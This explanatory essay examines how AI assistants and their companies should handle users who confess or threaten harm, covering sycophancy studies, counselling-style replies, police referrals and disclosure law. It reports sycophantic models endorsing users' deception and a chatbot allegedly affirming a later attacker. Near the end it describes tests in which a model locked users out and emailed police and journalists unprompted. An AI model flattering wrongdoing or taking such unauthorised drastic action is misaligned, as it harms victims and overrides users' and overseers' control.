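An assistant can do harm by being sycophantic, even if it gives no dangerous information. For example, when a user who has secretly read his partner's diary asks whether he was wrong, the assistant may reply that he was only looking for the truth. In a 2026 paper in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues found that leading AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating somebody. People who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic assistant also became less willing to repair it.

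Some legislators have proposed warning labels as a remedy. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested three of them. Each of the 2,610 participants used a version of GPT-4o to discuss a quarrel or awkward situation from their own life. The researchers had instructed the model to treat whatever the person had done as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable".

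One group saw no label, and a second saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI. The third group's banner added that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the fourth group's also warned that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being. The banner stayed above the chat throughout.

The simple AI label had no detectable effect. The two stronger labels made people trust the chatbot slightly less, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and see it as a little less objective. But they did not significantly reduce people's conviction that they had been in the right, or increase their willingness to apologise or make amends. People also felt just as understood by the chatbot.

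The experiment cannot rule out a small benefit from labels. For the strongest label, the plausible effects on people's belief that they were right ranged from a reduction of 0.20 standard deviations to a very slight increase, and Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter. But any benefit was probably too small to make up for an assistant that keeps taking the user's side.

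The participants discussed things like leaving someone out or interfering in someone else's business, and none of them had to admit a crime. The effect on a man who hits his wife might be weaker, because he knows that other people condemn it, or stronger, because he has been looking for someone who doesn't. He is likely to describe the argument in a way that makes her look worse, and the assistant has only his account.

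Ibrahim and colleagues suggest changing the assistant's behaviour instead. Before taking a side, for example, it could ask questions that help users reason about what happened. Counsellors have long used a similar approach.

### Listening without approving

Motivational interviewing is a counselling method that the psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed, originally for people with drinking problems. The counsellor asks open questions, reflects back what the client seems to mean, and draws out the client's own reasons for changing. The method is based on the idea that people who feel attacked tend to defend what they are doing. A drinker who hears that he is ruining his family may list the evenings he stayed sober, but if the counsellor asks what worries him about his drinking, he may mention his family himself.

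Suppose a father types "I hit my son last night." If the assistant answered with contempt and asked what kind of man hits a child, he would probably explain what the boy had done to deserve it, or close the app. Approval, such as telling him that children can push anyone too far, might make him feel better but would not make his son any safer.

A third reply neither insults the father nor excuses him: "You hit him, and it sounds as if that's bothering you. Is he hurt? What was happening just before?" The assistant recognises how he feels but states plainly that he hit the boy, and it asks whether the boy is hurt before asking what led up to it.

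An assistant should do more than reflect people's words back to them. ELIZA could have turned the father's sentence into "You hit your son", but a listener who never takes a position can seem to agree. Motivational interviewing also needs adapting when somebody else is in danger. A counsellor can often give a drinker time to decide whether he wants to change, but the boy should not have to wait until his father is ready. The assistant can be patient about the father's reasons while being direct about keeping the boy safe tonight, for instance by suggesting that another adult look after him.

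A British project took a similarly firm but helpful approach to people looking for sexual images of children. From 2022, anyone in the UK who searched Pornhub for terms linked to such images saw a warning that the material was illegal. A chatbot called reThink also offered to connect them with a confidential helpline run by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse.

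Researchers at the University of Tasmania evaluated the project and reported in 2024 that searches of this kind fell while it ran. In roughly four-fifths of the sessions in which a warning appeared, the person did not search for such material again. Far fewer people accepted the offer of help. The chatbot appeared millions of times but led to only about 70 calls and online chats with the helpline.

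The fall in searches is encouraging, but its cause is uncertain. The researchers could not compare people who saw the warning with a randomly chosen group who did not. They also counted sessions rather than people, so someone who stopped searching may have come back the next day or gone to a different site. The few contacts with the helpline may still have been important, since these people rarely tell anyone. reThink was a simple scripted chatbot, and most people saw it without confessing anything to it.

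In November 2026 OpenAI announced interventions that "interrupt harmful behavior and point people toward help" (*Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), a user who tries to find abusive material in ChatGPT will see a warning that explains the consequences. OpenAI will also remove the conversation and pause the user's access for 24 hours, but keep specialist support available. People who keep trying may face longer restrictions, lose their accounts or be reported to the authorities. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation was among those that advised the company.

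Both projects stop the search and offer help at the same moment, but a ChatGPT user has more reason to be afraid, because he may be logged in under his own name and has just read that the company might report him if he continues. The fear may deter him more effectively than the warning on Pornhub would. It may also make him less willing to click on anything labelled as help, unless the helpline is clearly independent of OpenAI. The measures are too new for anyone to know which effect is stronger.

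### Four replies

The right reply depends on whether the harm is over, continuing, imagined or intended. The table gives an invented message for each.

| What the user types | What to acknowledge | What to ask | What to help with | What to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Last year I hit a cyclist and drove off. I think about it every day." | The guilt, and that the cyclist may have been badly hurt | What the user wants to do about it now | Finding a criminal lawyer and preparing for the meeting | Hiding evidence or inventing a story |
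| "I take £20 a week from the old man I care for. What can I tell his daughter about the shopping bills?" | That this is hard to admit, and that the man is losing money | Whether he is going without anything he needs | Stopping, working out the debt and telling the daughter | A false explanation of the bills |
| "I keep picturing punching my brother-in-law." | The anger | What happened, and whether the user feels close to doing it | Getting through the next family dinner | Nothing so far |
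| "I'm going to my ex's tonight to hurt her. When's the last bus?" | That the user is very angry or upset | Whether they have already left, whether they have a weapon, and who could come and be with them | Staying away tonight and calling for help | The bus time, and anything else that brings them closer to her |

The main temptation with the driver is to be too comforting. "Anyone would have panicked" is untrue and leaves out the cyclist. Anthropic discusses a milder case, in which someone's pet has died of an illness that a vet could have prevented. Claude should not claim that nothing could have been done, but it can point out that things look clearer in hindsight. Similarly, an assistant could truthfully tell the driver, "You were frightened, and you left someone who may have needed help." It should also suggest saving the details for a lawyer, since the chat is probably not privileged.

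The carer wants help lying to the daughter, so the assistant has to refuse that request but still offer help. It could say, "I won't help hide this from her, but I can help you work out how to tell her." If the thefts have gone on for a year, the carer owes £1,040, and a repayment plan would make that conversation easier. The assistant should also say clearly that the daughter needs to know. Quietly putting the money back would be better than keeping it, but the old man would still depend on someone who had stolen from him, and nobody else would know to check.

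An assistant is more likely to overreact to the user who imagines punching his brother-in-law. Many people have violent thoughts, and a reply full of emergency numbers would suggest that his are unusually dangerous. He would probably keep the next one to himself. Asking him directly whether he intends to do it is enough to begin with. OpenAI's rule against asking about intentions does not prevent this, because he has not requested anything and the answer would affect what support he needs. If he says he only wants to complain about the man, the assistant can let him. Anthropic allows users to turn off suggestions of professional help in this situation, provided there are no signs of risk. If he replies that he has put a bat in the car, his case moves to the last row.

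A bus timetable is normally as harmless as whittling, but in the last case it would help the user reach someone he says he is going to hurt. The assistant should say plainly that it won't help him get there, and keep the reply short, since a furious person is unlikely to read a long one. "Stay where you are for now. Who could come over?" would help more than explaining assault law. Anthropic requires Claude to direct users to emergency services when someone's life is at risk, even if the business that built the app has restricted Claude to another topic.

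Asking about a weapon is more controversial. In OpenAI's Model Spec, an example of a bad reply to "I want to shoot someone" asks whether the user already has a gun, but it also offers advice on getting one, which is a much worse mistake. An assistant can reasonably ask about a weapon in order to help put distance between it and the person, for example by suggesting that they leave it with a neighbour. If the assistant asked only to collect evidence, it would be interrogating the person while pretending to help.

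If he says he was joking, the assistant can say it is glad to hear that. It should still not tell him when the last bus leaves. If he was joking, he can look up the time in a few seconds.

### Does a refusal drive people away?

The most serious objection to this approach is that the people who most need to hear "don't" may leave as soon as an assistant refuses them. They came to a machine partly to avoid disapproval, and a refusal may feel like disapproval. They might then turn to a less careful chatbot or a forum that encourages them, or they might stop talking to anyone.

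This seems plausible, but there appears to be no direct test of it. The Tumbler Ridge case may be relevant because OpenAI had banned the attacker's account before the shooting. According to Security Management, she opened a second account and went on using ChatGPT until shortly before the attack. The ban may have made her harder to notice, since a new account has no history of warning signs. One case cannot show how most people react, but it is a reason to doubt that shutting someone out ends the danger.

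The objection also treats refusing a request, ending the chat and closing the user's account as the same thing. An assistant that refuses to give a bus time can keep talking to the user. If it ends the chat, they can talk again only if the user starts another. If the company closes the account, it loses any further chance to dissuade the user unless he opens a new one. The risk of driving someone away probably increases with each step, so it is a much stronger reason against ending a chat than against refusing one request.

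Keeping the conversation going helps only if it prevents more violence than it provokes. Suppose 1,000 people are fixated on violence, and 20 of them will hurt someone if the assistant ends the chat. If it keeps talking, it might dissuade five of the 20 but make two others angry enough to attack. That leaves 17 attackers, so continuing is better. A more sycophantic assistant might dissuade only two and provoke five others, leaving 23, so stopping would be better. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. A conversation might be worse than none if it resembles the one alleged in a lawsuit by the family of a child wounded at Tumbler Ridge, in which ChatGPT acted as the attacker's trusted confidant and affirmed her emotions.

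A company that worries about driving people away therefore has a reason to make its assistant better at disagreeing. It could also let the assistant end a chat only after it has tried and failed to change the subject or calm the person down. The last message could then give the number of a crisis line and say when the user can come back. OpenAI plans to keep specialist support available when it pauses someone's access for seeking abuse images, and it could do the same for someone fixated on violence.

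## When may a company pass a conversation to the police?

In the United States, a company may tell the police about a user's conversation if it believes in good faith that somebody could soon die or be seriously hurt. It rarely has to report anything except child sexual abuse material, so it mostly decides for itself. It has the best reason to call the police when a trained person has read the conversation in context and found a serious threat to an identifiable target, or clear preparations for an attack. None of the big American companies has published rules quite that specific.

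*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "proactive referral" for a company notifying the police or another authority about a user's conversation without a request from that authority. Police with a warrant already suspect the user, whereas in a referral the company is the first to suspect anyone, based on words the user may have thought were private.

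### From a flag to a referral

OpenAI described its process in April 2026. It begins with software that searches for worrying activity. Some tools are simple, such as blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. Others are AI models that can reason about a conversation, so they might detect a threat that contains no suspicious words.

Trained staff then read what the software has flagged, along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour. They may dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a more detailed investigation. The investigators rate the risk using criteria that OpenAI has not published, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not mentioned a target,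 a weapon or a date. OpenAI does not report most bans to the police, and users can appeal against a ban. It does not mention any appeal against a referral, and an appeal would be of little use once the police had acted.

Human review depends on having enough reviewers. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, OpenAI has too few to keep up with the millions of messages they must search. If so, human review could protect harmless users but still come too late to help a victim.

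OpenAI said it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. If about 800 million people use ChatGPT each week, that is roughly one referral for every four million users. The company did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats to particular people, how many led to arrests or charges, or whether the number was rising (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

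To judge how well the process works, we would need to know how many of the 200 users were dangerous, and how many dangerous users the reviewers read about but did not report. Even a count of arrests would not be enough, and a count of referrals leaves out the dangerous users who were not reported. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing any of these figures.

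OpenAI also said its referrals were disrupting violent plots, and linked to two news reports as evidence. In one, Brazilian police arrested a farmer whom they accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and then went home with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. The referral may have saved the boy's life, but the arrest doesn't prove that it did.

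### A ban, an arrest and a diary

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a Canadian user's account for graphic descriptions of gun violence. The Wall Street Journal later revealed that several reviewers had urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities, according to Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post*. The leaders decided against it and closed the account, and the user opened another. In February 2026, she killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five pupils and a teacher at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

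OpenAI explained that it had not found a credible and imminent plan. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police, and families of the victims have sued. The company's mistake seems clearer now than it can have been in June 2025, eight months before the attack, but its own staff had argued for a report at the time.

We don't know whether reporting the chats to the police would have prevented the shooting. They already had other reasons to worry about her and might only have visited. They might also have combined the chats with what they knew and looked for guns in the house.

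In the second case, OpenAI did tell the FBI about the Florida man who allegedly described to ChatGPT, repeatedly, how he would rape and kill his former girlfriend, and the police arrested him. The OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida*, an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, credits the report with preventing harm. That is plausible, since he had a particular victim in mind and kept writing about her. But he had not been convicted, and nobody can observe what he would have done without the report.

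The third case also comes from Florida. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that a 30-year-old woman allegedly told Claude at 5:10 a.m. on 26 September that she was going to "shoot up the sheriff's" office immediately. About twenty hours later, she allegedly wrote that this was the last chance, she was done and she had got a new gun that day. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, its reviewers read them, and the company contacted the police. *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* (Downing, 2026) counts this as at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August.

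Deputies arrested her at home. The sheriff said she told them she used AI like a "diary". Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat, a felony that carries up to 15 years in prison. The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment, where she is due to answer the charge, for 2 November (Constantin, 2026, *Florida woman arrested after Anthropic reported her Claude chat to police*). The messages come from an arrest report, and a court would still have to decide whether they amounted to a crime.

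That may be difficult because of the wording of Florida's law. *Felony or free speech* (McArthur, 2022) quotes the law as applying when someone sends a threat "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". Prosecutors could argue that Anthropic's staff were able to read the messages and did. Her lawyer could reply that she was writing to a piece of software. If the prosecutors are right, the company's monitoring helped to make the threat a crime as well as uncovering it.

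The speaker's beliefs also matter. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that a speaker at least consciously disregarded the risk that others would take the words as a threat. Someone who thinks she is writing a diary may not have considered that anyone else would read it.

### What the law allows and what it requires

The idea that a listener must sometimes break a confidence comes largely from a killing in California. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, who was easily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who detained Poddar briefly, decided he was rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later he killed her.

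In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Other states have adopted versions of this duty to protect, though some permit therapists to give a warning without requiring it. California's current statute applies when a patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim.

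The psychologist in *Tarasoff*, a case people often cite as a reason to call the police, did call them. The court was concerned that nobody had protected the victim. An AI company that tells the police about a man's threat against his former girlfriend has done roughly what that psychologist did, and she may still not know about the threat.

The duty applies to therapists. For companies, the closest federal law is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which generally bars providers of email and similar services from handing over the contents of people's messages. One exception lets a provider disclose messages to the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The provider may share only messages that relate to the emergency. The exception does not require a company to disclose anything.

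The emergency exception would not let a company report the driver who confesses to hitting a cyclist last year, because the emergency is over. Another covers messages that a provider obtained inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime. A company that scans every chat for signs of violence would have trouble calling its discovery inadvertent. The Act may not apply to assistants at all, since Congress wrote it for services that carry messages between people. If it doesn't, companies may have even more freedom to share chats, because the main limits would be other privacy laws and their own terms.

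Child sexual abuse material is the big exception. An online provider that learns of apparent material must report it, even if no child is in immediate danger, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house that passes the reports on to the police. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a quarter, compared with its 200 or so referrals over violence. OpenAI may send several reports about the same user or picture, so these figures are not counts of offenders.

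The scale of this system is also a reason to be cautious about mandatory reporting. Cheon and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Grossman and colleagues that found problems with the quality of reports and police forces that had more than they could handle. An officer can at least look at a picture and classify it. If companies had to report every apparent threat, the police would receive huge numbers of sentences like "I'm going to kill my husband" and would have to find out what each writer meant.

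The European Union already imposes a broader duty. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell the authorities promptly when they learn of information that makes them suspect that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen. Hosting services, such as social networks, store information for their users. It is less clear that the duty covers conversations with an assistant.

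Canada's government introduced the Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, on 10 June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit*, it is the first Canadian bill to impose direct safety duties on AI chatbots. A safety duty need not involve the police. For example, a duty to make chatbots refuse to help plan attacks would not have required OpenAI to report the account it closed.

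### Should a company have a therapist's duty?

The simplest argument for referral is that it can save lives with little harm to most users. Many attackers tell somebody beforehand, and an attacker with no friends may tell only an assistant. If a company's staff read a credible threat and do nothing, they withhold information that the intended victim would badly want. A neighbour who overheard the same threat through a wall would probably call the police, and few people would blame him for invading anyone's privacy.

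Lior (2026), as summarised by Cheon and colleagues, argues that AI companies could owe a narrow duty to protect or warn, modelled on *Tarasoff* and decided case by case. The comparison is reasonable in that users tell assistants things they might tell a therapist, and a company that invites such conversations has some responsibility for what it learns.

The rule therapists follow for reporting threats would produce many more mistakes if AI companies used it. A therapist usually knows the patient. If a man says he could kill his wife, his therapist can ask what he means, watch his face as he answers, and remember how he talked last month. A reviewer at an AI company may never have read anything else he wrote, and cannot ask him what he meant. The company's software also scans the messages of hundreds of millions of people, while a therapist has perhaps a few dozen patients.

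A legal duty to report would also lead companies to report too much when they are unsure, if courts could punish them for missing an attack but not for sending the police to a harmless user. Even without such a duty, the families' lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge and the bad publicity already make staying silent look riskier than reporting a user to the police.

### What happens after the call

How sure a company should be before it calls the police depends on what the police will do. Suppose that a referral has a 30 per cent chance of stopping a real attacker, and that a police visit to a harmless user does one-hundredth as much harm as an attack. The company should then refer the user if the chance that the user is dangerous exceeds about 3 per cent. If the visit is a quiet conversation that does only a thousandth as much harm as an attack, the threshold falls to about one in 300. If officers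 tend to arrest and charge people, so that a mistaken referral does a tenth as much harm as an attack, the threshold rises to 25 per cent.

These figures are invented, but police forces do differ. McArthur found that officers in Lee County, where deputies arrested the woman with the diary, had used the same law to arrest at least two dozen children between the start of 2020 and late 2022. A reviewer who expects a welfare check may get a teenager arrested. OpenAI has users in almost every country, so its reviewers can hardly know how each local force will respond, particularly if the FBI passes the information on.

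The police can also make an emergency worse. Cheon and colleagues cite Marks (2019), who warned that automated detection of suicide risk on social media could lead to confrontations with officers or needless detention in hospital. Visiting someone who is frightened and has a gun is dangerous. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not then referring cases of self-harm to the police, though the reason it gave was users' privacy.

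Christakis (2026) objects to companies making this decision. They make it privately and on a huge scale, using an emergency exception designed for email, and reveal little about their criteria or how often they are wrong. Police generally need a judge's approval to search a phone, but an employee may need only a manager's approval to send them a chat. Users cannot challenge the decision if they don't know about it.

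These objections do not justify ignoring a man who says he is outside his wife's office with a knife. They are much stronger against referring vague or distant threats, where danger is less likely and there is time to try something else.

### Do people stop talking?

A chilling effect occurs when people say less, or do not seek help, because they fear being watched or reported. If news of police referrals makes dangerous users say less, companies will detect fewer threats and assistants will have fewer chances to talk anyone out of violence.

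Indirect evidence suggests that surveillance can silence people. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American government surveillance in 2013, people viewed fewer Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive subjects and made fewer searches that they thought might attract official attention. Cheon and colleagues cite studies of these changes but call the evidence analogical. Someone struggling not to hit his wife may want an answer much more than someone reading about terrorism out of curiosity, who loses little by stopping.

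If people stop confiding in an assistant because they might be reported to the police, whether that loss cancels out the benefit of referral depends on how much good the conversations were doing. Suppose 60 people who would otherwise attack somebody confide in an assistant, which dissuades one in ten of them. Without referrals, it prevents six attacks. Suppose the company then reports everyone the assistant fails to dissuade, and the police stop 30 per cent of those people. The assistant and the police together prevent 37 per cent of the attacks that people who still confide would have carried out. The policy therefore does more harm than good only if at least 44 of the 60 stop confiding.

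If the same 60 people see a therapist who dissuades half of them, treatment alone prevents 30 attacks. Adding reporting raises the share prevented to 65 per cent of those who still talk, but if 14 or more keep quiet, the policy prevents fewer attacks than treatment alone. Silence does more harm when the listener would have been more helpful. This calculation covers only attackers and leaves out the far larger number of harmless people who might avoid asking for help with a disturbing thought.

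In a 2014 paper in the *Journal of Law and Economics*, the economist Griffin Edwards studied how duty-to-warn laws for therapists affected homicides. States introduced these laws at different times and in different forms, so Edwards could compare changes in homicide rates between states that adopted them and states that did not. The paper concluded that laws making a warning mandatory increased homicides by 5 per cent. This might be because patients avoided treatment or hid their thoughts, or because therapists turned dangerous patients away.

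The method controls for lasting differences between states, such as in gun ownership, and for changes that affect the whole country, but it cannot control for everything. Courts and legislatures did not adopt these laws at random, and some may have acted because violence was already a growing concern. The crack epidemic also reached states at different times and could have raised homicides for reasons unrelated to therapy. State homicide rates also don't show whether any patient kept quiet.

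The effect is also surprisingly large. With 20,000 homicides a year, a 5 per cent increase nationwide would mean 1,000 more. Since most killers were probably never going to see a therapist, the laws would have had to change the behaviour of a large share of those who might have. Edwards's finding is a good reason not to assume that a duty to warn saves lives, but it is weak evidence about AI companies, whose assistants may prevent less violence than therapists do and whose users may never have heard of a conversation being referred to the police.

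### Eight criteria

Cheon and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding when a referral is justified. They start from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that passing on information respects privacy if it follows the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. For example, a patient expects a doctor to tell a nurse about a rash but not to tell the patient's employer. When a chat moves from the assistant to a reviewer, then to the police and then to a prosecutor, its reader and purpose change at each step, so each step needs its own justification.

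To decide how strict each criterion should be, Cheon and colleagues compared three sets of American rules that allow disclosure to prevent harm: the emergency exception for messages, federal rules on health information, and California's rules for psychotherapists. All three require a serious threat and some honest basis for believing it exists, so the researchers always require both. Only California's rules require an identifiable victim, so the researchers allow narrow exceptions to that condition. They also added their own conditions, including human review.

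The table applies their criteria to the diary case. "Presumptive" means a company should meet the criterion except in narrow circumstances it has published beforehand.

| Criterion | Strength | The diary case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required | Met, if the reported messages are accurate |
| 2. Imminent harm | Presumptive | Probably met |
| 3. An identifiable person, place or group at risk | Presumptive | Met: the sheriff's office |
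| 4. A judgement based on facts, made by a person, using factors published in advance | Required | The first two apparently met, the third not |
| 5. A suitable recipient, with the police only for risks to others | Recommended | Met |
| 6. Only the necessary information | Required | Unknown |
| 7. Separate control over using the chat to punish the user | Recommended, for the state | No sign of it |
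| 8. Notice of the rules beforehand, and of the referral afterwards | Required beforehand, recommended afterwards | Partly met beforehand; no stated policy of telling users afterwards |

Imminence can be hard to judge. The woman allegedly said she was going at once, but about twenty hours later she was typing to Claude again, which made her first message look less like a plan. A reviewer who had both messages could still reasonably have worried more after the second, because the new gun made it look more like a plan. Waiting for her to name a time would have been a poor test.

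The sixth criterion can be difficult to apply, as the Brazilian case shows. The farmer's lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators only what the farmer typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Leaving out the replies protects privacy in one sense, because the police read less. But a reply that began with "In the next scene" could show that a threat was part of a story. A company should include context that could clear the user, because the least information that makes someone look dangerous may not be enough to judge him fairly.

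On the seventh, Cheon and colleagues suggest that a judge should review a referred chat before prosecutors can use it to punish the user for the chat itself. They could still use the chat as ordinary evidence of another crime. This seems a sensible way to separate prevention from punishment. Deputies may have had good reason to visit the woman and find out whether she had a gun, even if a court later decides that writing to Claude was not a crime.

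Under the framework, Anthropic's referral was not justified because the company had not published the facts that would lead to a referral, which the framework requires. None of the six companies that Cheon and colleagues studied had published them, so none could justify any referral. This is too strict, because the people in the sheriff's office were in no less danger when Anthropic's policy was vague. Anthropic should correct its failure to publish clear rules, but that failure would have been a bad reason to ignore this threat.

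The criteria may also let companies stay silent too often. They would have supported a report about the Tumbler Ridge account only if the chats had revealed an imminent attack on an identifiable target, or concrete preparations such as getting a weapon. Graphic descriptions of gun violence would not have been enough. Cheon and colleagues accept that requiring imminence has a downside, and they allow the exception for preparations to reduce it. Preparation was also one of the better predictors of violence among people who had made threats. But a company that followed these rules would still sometimes read an attacker's messages without alerting the police.

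### What six companies have promised

Cheon and colleagues also read 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Three of the researchers judged each company on eight points, and all three agreed on 41 of the 48 judgements.

OpenAI had disclosed the most about when it refers conversations to the police. In its safety notices, it was the only company to limit referrals to imminent risks to people's lives or safety and to say that people decide whether to make them. Yet its privacy policy lets it share information with governments to protect its rights or property. A user who has threatened nobody can't tell from the two documents which rule applies. If the broader one does, most of the difference between OpenAI and the other companies disappears.

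Anthropic may share data to prevent "serious harm to any person or to property", and reserves the right to report users at its sole discretion. Microsoft may report limited information if the company, an employee or a customer is the victim of a crime. Google and xAI did not name the police as recipients in the relevant provisions. None of the six companies required an identifiable target, specified which facts would trigger a referral, or said it tells users after making one.

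A company's practice can differ from its published policy. Anthropic had not promised that a person would review a chat before a referral, but reviewers apparently did read the woman's messages. The study is therefore better evidence of what users can find out than of how carefully companies behave. All three evaluators also helped write the paper and worked from the same guidelines, so their agreement is better evidence that their judgments were consistent than that they were correct.

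### Telling a parent or a friend

A company can sometimes alert someone other than the police. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a feature that lets an adult name a trusted contact. If its software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. This differs from a police referral because the user chose the contact and is told about the possible notice, and the contact receives no transcript.

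Teenagers have less choice. Parents who have linked their account to their child's may get an alert from OpenAI if its staff see signs of acute distress. The parents cannot read the conversations, but OpenAI gives them the information it thinks they need to keep the child safe. Since July they also get an alert if OpenAI closes the child's account over violence, according to Constantin. Meta alerts parents when a teenager clearly refers to hurting themselves, and leans towards alerting them when the meaning is ambiguous. It accepts more false alarms than a company should when deciding whether to call the police, which is reasonable if a mistaken alert leads only to an awkward conversation between parent and child.

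Alerting parents would make things worse for some families. A boy may be writing about violence because his father beats him, and an alert could lead to another beating. A parent may also be the person in danger, as in Tumbler Ridge, where the attacker killed her mother first. If their accounts had been linked, a warning might have helped her mother act or leave, or it might have started a fight. Reviewers should check whether the threat involves a parent before sending an alert.

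Alerts to parents can also fail. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, describes tests with more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents. The testers wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating, and received no alerts. Detection might be easier on real accounts, which have a longer history, but a parent who assumes that no alert means all is well could be badly mistaken.

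A trusted contact could help with some threats against others. A man who knows he loses his temper might name his brother, who could come over and take the car keys. But OpenAI's feature is for self-harm, and people planning an attack are unlikely to name anyone to stop them. A friend is also a poor substitute for the police when a user is armed and on the way to a victim.

### When the assistant makes the call

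In all these cases the company made the report. OpenAI's detection system flagged what the Florida man had written, and OpenAI referred the case to the FBI. ChatGPT did not decide during the conversation to contact the FBI, although the headline on the OECD's summary credits it with reporting him.

An assistant with access to email or a telephone could in principle report somebody by itself. In May 2025, Anthropic described tests of Claude Opus 4 in which researchers gave the model access to a computer, told it to take initiative and placed it in invented situations where its users were doing something seriously wrong. The model often took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and the police. An ordinary chat does not combine these conditions, but more people now give assistants access to their email and files.

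Anthropic and OpenAI both tell their models not to report wrongdoing to outsiders on their own initiative. Anthropic's constitution for Claude accepts that reporting severe misconduct externally could in principle be right once other options have run out, but tells Claude to rule out doing so without authorisation for now. Anthropic's reasons are that Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes could be serious, and society has made no arrangements for such reports. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids an assistant from acting as an enforcer of laws or morality, and names whistleblowing and vigilantism as examples.

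This caution makes sense even for an assistant that reads people well. Suppose a woman uses her former husband's laptop to type a false confession to a murder plot in his name. A company's reviewers might be fooled too, but they can compare the confession with months of other messages, consult colleagues and take responsibility for the decision. If the assistant reported it by email within seconds, nobody would have time to notice that the writing does not sound like him. A flaw in the assistant's judgement would also recur wherever the same situation arose.

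Under the rule, an assistant can still refuse to help, tell the user to call an ambulance, and keep asking him to put the knife down. If a bleeding user asks an assistant that can make phone calls to call for help, it should do so, because the user has authorised the call. A developer could also build an assistant that alerts a human counsellor at a crisis service when somebody is in danger. The service would then be responsible for deciding when the assistant should send an alert and who should respond.

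## What should users be told before they disclose?

Before users confess anything, they should be told that the company behind the assistant may keep what they say, let its staff read it, and tell the police if somebody seems to be in danger. This warning may deter some people who confide in an assistant partly because they believe nobody else will find out. A man who was about to admit that he hits his wife might read it and close the app. He would then miss the assistant's advice to spend the night somewhere else, and his wife would be no safer.

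If a company avoided this drawback by letting users go on believing that their chats are private, the man would be risking prosecution without knowing it, and he would have good reason to feel tricked if his words turned up in court. News of arrests will probably correct many users' beliefs anyway, and frighten them more than a notice would.

### How much candour does honesty cost?

Nobody seems to have tested how a notice about the police affects what people tell an assistant. The closest evidence comes from surveys and medicine. In *Confidentiality Assurances and Response* (1995), Eleanor Singer, Dawn Von Thurn and Esther Miller reviewed experiments in which survey researchers promised confidentiality. The promises slightly improved responses to sensitive questions and made no clear difference otherwise. Singer and two other colleagues had found in 1992 that elaborate promises could put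 people off, apparently because they led people to expect alarming questions. A full page of warnings might also put off someone who only wants a recipe.

A medical experiment came closer to the choice that AI companies face. In 1997 Carol Ford and colleagues reported on 562 pupils at Californian high schools who had listened to a recording of a visit to the doctor. In one version the doctor promised complete confidentiality, in another the doctor promised it with exceptions, and in the third the doctor did not mention it. About 47 per cent of the pupils who heard either promise were willing to discuss sex, drugs and mental health with the doctor, compared with 39 per cent of those who heard none. The wording of the promise made a clear difference to whether they would come back:

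| What the doctor promised | Pupils willing to return |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% |
| Confidentiality with exceptions | 62% |
| Complete confidentiality | 72% |

By admitting the exceptions, the doctor lost 10 pupils in every 100 compared with promising complete confidentiality, a promise a real doctor could not have kept, but gained 9 compared with saying nothing about confidentiality. An honest notice from an AI company could therefore make users more or less candid, depending on what they would otherwise assume. It might reassure someone who suspects that staff read everything and report every crime, but it would probably make someone who thinks of the assistant as a diary more careful.

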